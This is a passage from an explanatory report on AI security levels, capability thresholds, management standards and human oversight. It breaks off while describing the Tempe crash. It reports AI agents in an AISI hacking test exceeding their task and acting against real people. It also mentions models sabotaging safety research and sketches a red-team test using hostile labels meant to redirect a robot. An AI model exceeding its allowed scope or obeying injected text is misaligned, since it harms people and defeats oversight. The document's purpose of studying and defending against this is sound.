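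An auditor can check the list, but the company needs an assurance case to show that it could stop the attackers. At SL3, it can get fairly direct evidence by hiring people about as skilled as a criminal syndicate to attempt the attacks. Their attempts have to cover every route. RAND warns that extra strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, attackers could steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a researcher's server, however well the company protected the main copy. The evidence should include a search for stray copies, an attempt to enter the building, and a test of what a disgruntled engineer could take.

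This approach gets weaker at SL4 and SL5 because no company can hire the equivalent of a major state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The absence of known thefts is also poor evidence of security, since advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations, and in 2024 RAND considered even that impossible.

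Evidence that a system can resist the strongest attackers therefore has to come mainly from its design. Showing that a network has no outside connection is more convincing than reporting that testers failed to find one. This is a good reason for a framework to specify hardware at the highest security levels, even if it leaves the choice open at lower ones.

### The same goal with the hardware specified

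Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a task force of security engineers from AI companies, government and data centres. They want companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of controls. Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for the user to fill in, and the draft fills in some of them and adds detailed guidance:

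| General control in NIST's catalogue | Measure in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Use diverse technologies for components that the organisation chooses | Two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, on every link between sites |
| Encrypt data in transit | Encryptors validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules |
| Prevent data from leaving | Hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data |
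| Assess components before accepting them | Tests on a sample of AI chips, for example that they reject unsigned code |

The draft also requires shielded racks for the computers that process the most sensitive models, because a spy could reconstruct information from the computers' electromagnetic emissions. The racks must reduce the power of those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Inspectors can measure whether a rack meets this requirement, which they can't do for a goal such as "stops a top-priority state operation".

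The limit on outgoing data shows both the value of a specific measure and what it depends on. The time needed to steal the weights over the network is at least

> size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

If the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, a thief who controls the whole link needs about 23 days to copy them, and at 10 kilobytes a second, more than six years. (These figures are invented; the draft leaves each organisation to set its own limit.) The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it. However, 10 kilobytes a second is about 1,700 English words a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they barely reduced productivity, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

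The measure also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company will need other controls if that stops being true. If engineers compress the 2-terabyte model to a quarter of its size, the six years become about 19 months. The attacker-based goal would stay the same, but the hardware setting would have to change.

A limit on data rates is almost useless for protecting ideas. A one-megabyte document that explains a new training method would get through the slower link in under two minutes, and an engineer could explain the method in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to such knowledge. It keeps the same classes of attacker, but its main defence is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole method. A company could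 reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The researchers call their framework descriptive because it sets out what each level would probably require and leaves the company to decide which level it needs.

A company may be unable to carry out the specified measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires things only a government can provide, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. Whether a private company can vet its staff well enough is an open question for Thiergart and colleagues. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, so for that threat the draft requires companies to quarantine and screen outside data and to invest in research.

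### Requirements triggered by what a model can do

Few models justify the cost of SL4 or SL5, so a framework needs a way to decide which ones do. One way is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra requirements begin to apply. METR's template has one for hacking. A model reaches it if it can succeed half the time at offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must have SL3 security before it develops such a model. Before releasing the model to customers, the company must also verify the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and try to block harmful outputs.

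This threshold is more directly tied to the danger than the AI Act's compute threshold, but a model's ability is harder to measure than its training compute. The measurement can go wrong in several ways.

A model may perform badly in a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or no tools. METR therefore requires "elicitation", in which testers use the best available methods to bring out what the model can do. As with red-teaming, if the testers fail to bring out a capability, that is still only weak evidence that someone who stole the model and had more time would fail too.

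Whether a model reaches the 50% threshold also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A model that solves a challenge 30% of the time stays below the threshold, but an attacker who can make three independent attempts has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one success. A single-attempt threshold is therefore too lenient for attacks that someone can retry unnoticed. Eight-hour challenges are also expensive to write, so samples are small and the measured success rate is imprecise. If a model solves 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 73%.

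The measurement can also overstate the danger. A hacking challenge has a known solution, and nobody is defending the target. A model that solves many challenges may still fail against a company whose staff notice the attack and change the passwords.

All these errors are more serious when a company has to secure a model before developing it, because it can't wait for the finished model's test results. METR's approach is to forecast when models will reach the next threshold, run lighter tests during development, and leave a safety margin. For example, a company might start work on SL3 when a model solves 20% of the challenges. Setting the margin requires judging how fast models improve between tests and how much the tests miss.

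Some abilities have no agreed measure. METR's template has a placeholder where the threshold for harmful manipulation should be, with a note that somebody should define a measurable one. Its threshold for sabotage lists unacceptable outcomes, such as a model undermining safety research inside the company, but includes no test score. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a threshold. Governments are working on parts of the problem. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, a network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institutes were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

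Until those measures improve, a capability threshold works better as a trigger for precautions than as proof that a model is harmless. METR's threshold for chemical and biological weapons takes this approach. A new model counts as having reached the threshold if it scores about as well on the relevant tests as models whose developers have already taken precautions, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

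### From a legal requirement to a test on a vehicle

The AI Act poses the problem of measurement for ordinary products as well as for the most capable models. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as some safety components, require robustness and security without prescribing how to achieve them. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to connect these rules to checks that an assessor could carry out. They grouped the legal duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from earlier EU ethics guidelines:

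- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability.

The researchers added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, because the Act makes specific demands about them.

The framework divides each requirement into parts and matches each part with methods of checking it. A method is a test if it measures how a system behaves and a control if it examines how a company works, a narrower sense of "control" than usual. Each method is also assigned to one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the company's processes and the final product. An assessor can use the labels for type and target to spot gaps, such as a company that has documented its processes thoroughly but has never tested its product.

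Their case study is an AI system that looks for cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The requirement for robustness leads to a check in four steps:

1. Article 15 of the Act is the legal basis for the requirement called technical robustness and safety.
2. The researchers divide it into resilience, robustness to attacks, safe fallback, and accuracy.
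3. For robustness to attacks they give one method, red-teaming. They classify it as a test and assign it to processes and the final product.
4. In the Scania project, testers attacked the detector with artificial attacks, including manipulated messages in the Precision Time Protocol, which keeps the clocks on a network synchronised.

The last step is specific enough for another engineer to understand what the testers tried. It is also a sensible attack to try, because an attacker who can shift a vehicle's clocks might make hostile messages look normal. But the case study doesn't report how many attacks the detector caught, how skilled the attackers were or what result would have counted as a failure. Under the method, an assessor only has to examine whether adversarial testing takes place, so a detector that missed every attack could satisfy it.

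A complete check would need a measurable requirement. For example, using invented figures, the detector might have to catch 99% of manipulations that shift a clock by more than a millisecond, in tests by people who know its rules, with at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving. The researchers leave such figures to each project, which is reasonable for a mapping meant for every sector, but two assessors could then use the same mapping and reach opposite conclusions.

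Only 13 of the mapping's 66 methods are tests, and five of those are for robustness. Transparency has two tests, and accountability has none. Some of this shortage is unavoidable, because no experiment can show whether a company has assigned responsibilities. Some entries in the Scania case describe work still to do, such as ensuring that the detector has a simpler fallback. The case is good evidence that engineers can apply the mapping to a real product, but it isn't evidence that the product complies or that assessors would agree with one another. The mapping also leaves out the functional-safety standards for road vehicles, which an assessor would need to judge what the vehicle should do after an alarm.

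### Why general wording gives way to specific measures

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and promised three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes them as tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs the tests and their surroundings. By 1 October AISI had made the changes and was resuming most of its testing.

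The general principle of least privilege might not have prevented this, because one can argue that a realistic hacking test requires internet access. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published later that month begin with the same principle but add specific measures for agents in training and testing. Under these practices, developers should restrict network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and discard each computing environment after one use.

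The agencies' reason is that developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". With a general rule, an engineer has to think of everything the agent should not reach, and the agent may find whatever the engineer forgot. If the engineer lists approved addresses instead, a forgotten address stays blocked, which causes a failed test run rather than an intrusion. An inspector can also read the list. The phrase "where possible" is justified because nobody can list in advance every website a research agent might need.

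The agencies link most of the specific measures to outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. They link the approved list, the gateway and the disposable environments to the same outcome, protecting networks from unauthorised use. If developers find a better way to contain agents, the agencies can replace these measures and keep the outcome. They expect to do so, and describe the practices as a guide to a fast-changing field.

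AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI plans to work out better practices with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements itself. Developers can therefore discard a bad measure before a committee writes it into a standard, but until then they can also ignore measures they find inconvenient.

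### Is "adequate robustness" an empty phrase?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, and many frameworks use "adequate" in the same way. A critic could object that these words mean nothing until someone chooses a metric. Without one, a developer whose system resists half of all attacks and another whose system resists 99% could both call their systems adequate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts a related problem, the definition of harms and acceptable risks, first among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

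The phrase does exclude some cases, so the objection goes too far. A developer that has never attacked its own system has no basis for calling its robustness adequate, and a court can reach that conclusion without a numerical threshold. RAND's levels also set meaningful requirements without a pass mark. For example, a company that has to stop its own staff as well as outsiders needs more than a flawless firewall. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides terms for making such requirements precise. It concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately, so a contract could cite a particular attack and specify what the attacker knows. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026 and intends it to inform other standards.

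A useful requirement specifies the attacker and the harm before it sets a numerical target. For example, "resists 99% of attacks" is precise, but it means little if the attacks come from a public collection that the developer used in training.

The warehouse robot's operator could require that no text the robot reads sends it outside its permitted zones. The assumed attacker is a supplier's employee who can print anything on a crate but cannot reach the warehouse network. Testers who have studied the planner for two weeks write 500 hostile labels, and the robot must stay in its zones every time. They also send 1,000 forbidden routes straight to the motion controller, which must reject them all. Only the first test needs repeating after an update to the planner, because it tests the model, while the second tests the system around it. The operator could also add a capability threshold that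 requires the integrator to restrict the planner's network access to approved addresses before installing any update that lets it write and run its own programs. The planner's developer should protect the weights to SL3, because a thief with a private copy could try out millions of labels before printing one.

A general framework doesn't need to include these numbers, but somebody has to set them before the tests begin. RAND's research on how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards treats requirements and verification of compliance as separate elements, and finds both critical. A framework can let the developer choose the metric if it also requires an independent assessor to approve that choice in advance. Without that step, the critic is right in practice, and a certificate of "adequate robustness" gives the buyer almost no information.

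## Organisational risk and management systems

Organisational risk is the risk of harm from how an organisation arranges duties, incentives, information and authority. Tests and safeguards depend on people whose job is to run them, read the results and act on failures.

The warehouse operator could get all four wrong without any new fault in the robot, and a better planner would not fix these problems. Nobody is responsible for retesting the robot after an update to the planner. The shift manager earns a bonus when lorries leave on time, and a retest delays lorries. The night shift knows that the robots slide near the loading bay when it rains, but it tells the maintenance contractor, who does not tell the head of safety. When the head of safety eventually finds out and wants the robots slowed down, only the integrator can change the speed limit.

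### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The main management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. Its clause numbers match those in ISO's quality and information security standards, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing system.

The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The other seven contain the requirements and fit the plan-do-check-act cycle, an old idea from quality control. An organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and acts on what it finds. The last column of the table shows what the warehouse operator might do:

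| Stage | Clause | What the organisation must do | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | Determine its role, whose needs matter, and which parts of the organisation the system covers | The operator records that it uses robots but does not build them |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy, provide resources and assign authority | The chief executive signs a policy and puts the head of safety in charge of it |
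| Plan | 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess risks and effects on people, choose how to treat them, and plan changes | The operator decides that no new planner goes into service without a retest |
| Plan | 7. Support | Provide competent people, training, communication and controlled documents | Two technicians learn to run the retest |
| Do | 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and keep the assessments up to date | The technicians retest each new planner and record the result |
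| Check | 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and have top management review them | An internal auditor finds an update with no retest |
| Act | 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | The integrator agrees to give notice of every update |

The case in the last row requires more than a late retest. ISO and IEC define corrective action as action to eliminate the cause of a failure and prevent it from happening again. The operator therefore has to find out why the technicians missed the update, because retraining them will not help if nobody told them about it.

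A company that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework will already have done some of the work that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. NIST published a crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk matches Govern 1.3, which covers deciding how much risk management a system needs, with the standard's clauses on risk assessment and treatment.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

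Under clause 6, a company decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's services. To reduce the risk that its information would appear in other customers' outputs, StackAware told its staff to opt out of training other companies' models wherever possible, and it chose a version of ChatGPT that does not train on what users type. It transferred part of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI, which had promised to indemnify customers, and it accepted a marginal risk that remained.

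The company then selects controls and checks them against Annex A, the standard's reference list, to make sure it has not overlooked any it needs (Cloud Security Alliance, *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*). The list has 38 controls under nine objectives. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary, the objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties.

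The company must also write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion, as Ami Mohandas explains in a guide to the annex. The warehouse operator might include controls on suppliers, because the developer can change the planner without asking. It might exclude controls on training data, because it trains no models. It could also add its own control, such as requiring staff to report every skid to the head of safety.

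An outsider can challenge specific lines in this statement. For example, if the operator starts sending recordings from its robots to the developer to improve the planner, its reason for excluding the data controls no longer holds, and a reader who knows about the recordings can point to the line that is now wrong.

### What a certificate shows

ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. Certification bodies such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV do, and their auditors read documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. It supports a claim of roughly this kind:

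Within the stated scope, the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements, and the auditors found it working in the records they examined.

A buyer should first read the scope of the certification. When a management system covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC treat that part as the whole organisation. For example, a logistics company could certify the office that runs its customer chatbot and leave out its warehouses.

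The company also sets its own level of acceptable risk. The standard requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it gives no figures. One operator could accept a minor collision every year and another only one every century, and both could hold the certificate. ISO/IEC also acknowledge, in a note to their definition of "control", that a control may not work even when the company has put it in place.

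Sampling adds a further limit. Suppose the operator installed 40 planner updates in a year and skipped the retest for four of them. If the auditor picks five updates at random, the chance that all five have a retest is

> 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

The auditor would therefore miss the problem more than half the time. With a sample of 20 updates, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

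A management-system certificate is evidence that a company has a working process, but does not show that its product is safe. A product standard with a prescribed braking test shows how far a robot slid on the day of the test, but gives no reason to think anyone will repeat the test after the robot's planner changes. The operator needs both kinds of evidence. The certificate is weaker evidence the more often careless companies obtain one, and how often they do is hard to judge for a standard that first appeared in December 2023.

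CEN, the European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it nationally. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 still does not prove compliance with the AI Act, for which European committees have drafted a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

### Four responsibilities for one risk

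ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign authority for two specific tasks, keeping the system in line with the standard and reporting on its performance. It leaves most other roles to the company. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, is more specific. Measure 8.1 of the Code concerns "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, and divides responsibility for them into four parts. The table adds how the warehouse operator could assign the same four:

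| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement | At the warehouse operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's safety committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers under them | The head of operations, with the warehouse manager under her |
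| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | The head of safety, who has no delivery targets |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The internal auditor, with a robotics laboratory |

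A developer that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. It can also divide the work differently to suit its structure. Small companies have lighter versions, such as one board member in place of a committee. The Code therefore combines a general requirement with an optional detailed solution, as New Zealand's building code did.

The arrangement deals with conflicting incentives by giving ownership and monitoring of a risk to different people. The head of research owns the risk because she can change the work that creates it. But she also wants to release the model, so a different executive has to check her assessment. The auditors report directly to the board, not to either executive.

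The wording of Measure 8.1 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice leaves doubt about who may hold which role. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification. The report interprets the measure by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose. It also considers proportionality, the principle that a duty should go no further than its aim requires, and compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then uses this analysis to derive priorities for developers and a detailed checklist.

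The Code is for model developers, so it would not bind the warehouse operator, but the operator can borrow its structure. When the developer announces a new planner, the warehouse manager arranges the retest. The head of safety decides what the retest must cover and sees the results. If the robot fails, the head of operations keeps the new planner out of service, even with lorries waiting. Later, the internal auditor compares the updates with the retests and reports any gaps to the safety committee. All of this depends on the operator hearing about each update, so the contracts should oblige the developer to notify the integrator, and the integrator to notify the operator.

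People responsible for managing risk need resources as well as titles, and Measure 8.2 requires developers to give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of safety who cannot see the robots' logs has to rely on what the warehouse manager chooses to mention. A risk register, a running list of risks, is one way to pass such information upwards. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how organisations can use registers of technology risks to build a picture of risk across the whole enterprise. With a register, reports of the skids by the loading bay could reach the safety committee instead of staying with the contractor.

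Measure 8.3 of the Code requires a healthy risk culture and suggests indicators that an assessor can look for. In a company with such a culture, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. They use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a risk and has reasonable grounds to believe it.

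Banks have long used a similar division, the three lines model. The business that takes a risk owns it, a separate function monitors it, and internal auditors examine both. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, warns that poor culture undermines even well-designed frameworks. It also advises care with in-between roles, such as a "1.5" line, because they can dilute responsibility. For example, if the operator appointed a robot safety champion within the operations team, the warehouse manager and the head of safety might each assume the champion was checking the updates.

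### Rules that AI companies write for themselves

A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer of highly capable models will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks, usually with capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

Companies know their own models well and can revise a policy quickly, but they also make choices that outsiders may never notice. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, yet nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Developers would have to disclose what they had decided but could still decide as they liked,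 so the duty to disclose would not depend on any particular method.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the written commitments of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42, from the United Arab Emirates. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and suggested improvements.

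Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion:

| Dimension | What the framework should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and to model how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
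| Risk analysis and evaluation | A maximum acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent challenge, audit and transparency | 20% | 75% |

The overall ceiling is 54%, which equals the simple average of the four ceilings in the table, as expected if the four dimensions carry equal weight and the finer weighting applies within each dimension.

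Almost all companies were weak on three subjects. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

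Governance had the largest gap between the median and the ceiling. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The Code of Practice describes much the same posts under monitoring and assurance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could draw on established governance practice from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still in development. If so, companies could improve fastest on governance, and low scores there are harder to excuse.

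The promises are also weakly worded. Companies often say that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, without making clear who can decide on it or veto it. Several measure their risk against their competitors' risk. If one company relaxes a safeguard because its rival did, the rival can cite that decision to justify relaxing another, and both can say that they followed their policies.

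The scores measure whether companies' documents contain certain commitments, not how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, that they did not assess how good the commitments were, and that scoring involves judgement. A careful company would score badly if its policy was short. METR released its example framework into the public domain, so a company could also raise its score just by copying the text. The criteria follow a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had earlier published with others, and a company could reasonably dispute that benchmark. Even so, the findings on vague wording are fairly strong evidence, because anyone can read the quotations and see whether a promise is specific enough to tell if a company has broken it.

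California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A law of this kind makes a company's promises enforceable, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a developer that says it "may consider" pausing is much harder to hold to account than one that commits to pause in defined circumstances. The European approach reduces this problem by specifying what a signatory's framework must contain, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations.

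Stelling and colleagues' scores apply to the versions they assessed, and companies keep revising their policies. The researchers found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They want companies to publish logs of their changes, with reasons, so that readers can tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU Code. A company can publish such an explanation without changing its commitments, so checking whether a framework has become stronger requires comparing the old text with the new.

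### Do management systems improve results?

The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 US states that introduced management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The rules required factories to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

Bennear compared changes in pollution over several years at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to the rules and some not. Plants under the rules had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to take measures that reduce pollution at its source. This is encouraging because state law imposed the rules, whereas plants that join a voluntary programme might simply be those that already cared about pollution.

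There are two main reasons for caution. States that adopt such rules may also differ in other ways that reduce pollution, such as having keener inspectors. Plants also report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database that Bennear used. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Plants might report false reductions if they expect no checks, or start counting releases they used to miss if they do expect them. Another version of the paper used differences in the timing and design of states' pollution prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution.

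Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the quality management standard ISO 9001 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. ISO 9001 is much closer in form to ISO/IEC 42001, since both have the same basic structure and lead to a certificate.

Companies choose whether to adopt ISO 9001, so adopters may have already been better run before they adopted it. Levine and Toffel therefore estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard, using characteristics such as its past injury costs, and compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. Only about 0.6% of the yearly company records they used for matching show an adoption.

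Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings. Levine and Toffel found weaker results for safety. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but total injury costs did not. Matching also cannot remove unrecorded differences between companies, such as an unusually capable manager who might both seek certification and keep the company in business.

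Together, the studies make it plausible that a management system changes what a company does, but they give little reason to expect a certificate to prevent many injuries. ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising. Bennear's result is more relevant to AI in one respect, because the rules in that study aimed directly at reducing harm. But a factory that uses less of a chemical saves money by buying less of it, whereas retesting robots mostly adds to an operator's costs. Plants also pollute every year, while a serious AI accident may be so rare that neither certified nor uncertified companies have one during a study.

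Few companies have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for long, so researchers would have to wait before repeating this work for that standard. They would also need certified and uncertified companies to count and report harm in the same way, as plants do for toxic releases.

### The paperwork objection

A critic of management systems can accept these findings and still argue that the systems reward paperwork. Auditors examine records, so companies learn to produce good records, and technicians fill in forms about robot tests when they should be running the tests. A careless company with a skilled compliance department gets certified, and its managers may then believe that the danger is under control. The Nimrod's safety case took years to produce and still left the fatal risk unresolved.

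*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* describes "quasi-regulatory" programmes, which do not require companies to change how they pollute but may require other actions, such as filing reports. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) use the title term both for laws that require companies to plan and for programmes that encourage planning, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Bennear's evidence concerns laws, so it does not automatically apply to voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

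Paperwork is a problem when the records would look the same whether or not anyone had done the work. A signed statement that "all updates were reviewed" has this problem. A list of retests is better, because an auditor can compare it with the planner versions in the robots' logs. The auditor can also ask which updates the review has stopped. If the operator has reviewed 40 updates and never delayed one, either all 40 were good or the review is a formality. Putting a deliberately faulty planner on a robot in a closed test area would help show which is true, since a working review should reject it.

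Bennear's result supports this reply, because rules that required little more than analysis and planning were followed by larger falls in releases. Writing a plan can make managers notice waste they had overlooked. But the plants also had to report a number that outsiders could read. A system that produces only internal documents lacks this outside check.

The reply is therefore strongest where an auditor can get evidence that the people under review did not write. At the warehouse, the auditor should get the list of updates from the planner's developer and the planner versions from the robots. If the warehouse manager supplies the lists of both updates and retests, an update he forgot will be missing from both, and the lists will still match.

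## Human risk and human oversight

An audit can show that somebody retested the robot, but once the shift starts, the operator depends on its supervisor. The supervisor's mistakes are one kind of human risk, a term with three meanings. It can mean error or over-reliance by a system's users, as when a supervisor approves a dangerous route because the last thousand were fine. It can mean deliberate misuse, as when a worker sends the robot to carry stolen goods to the loading bay. It can also mean harm to the people a system affects, whether or not they use it. The Australian government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 2025) includes psychological harm, lost job opportunities, and harm to groups and society under this last meaning.

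Each kind of risk needs its own remedy. A clearer screen helps an honest supervisor, but stopping a thief requires access limits and logs. None of these measures helps a worker who has to rush to keep ahead of the robots. Human oversight, in which a person watches a system and can step in, is mainly a defence against the system's errors. But overseers make mistakes too, and some may misuse the system.

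### In the loop and on the loop

Under human-in-the-loop control, a person reviews and approves an output before the system acts on it. Under human-on-the-loop control, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In a warehouse that uses robots, a supervisor who approves each plan is in the loop, one who watches the robots and can stop them is on the loop, and a manager who reads the monthly collision figures is over the loop.

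An overseer needs five things:

- **Information.** The supervisor has to see where the robot is going and who is in the aisle.
- **Competence.** The supervisor has to recognise a bad plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills that overseers need.
- **Time.** There has to be long enough to understand a problem and act on it.
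- **Authority.** The supervisor must be free to stop a robot even if a lorry then leaves late.
- **A means to intervene.** The stop control has to work.

The supervisor's time is the easiest constraint to check with arithmetic. Suppose the planner produces 5,000 plans a day, around the clock, and one supervisor at a time approves them. That leaves about 17 seconds for each plan. If comparing a plan with the map takes 30 seconds, even a perfect supervisor can check only 58% of them and has to approve the rest without checking them, though the operator could still truthfully tell a customer that a human approves every move.

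### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was roughly 110 metres away, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

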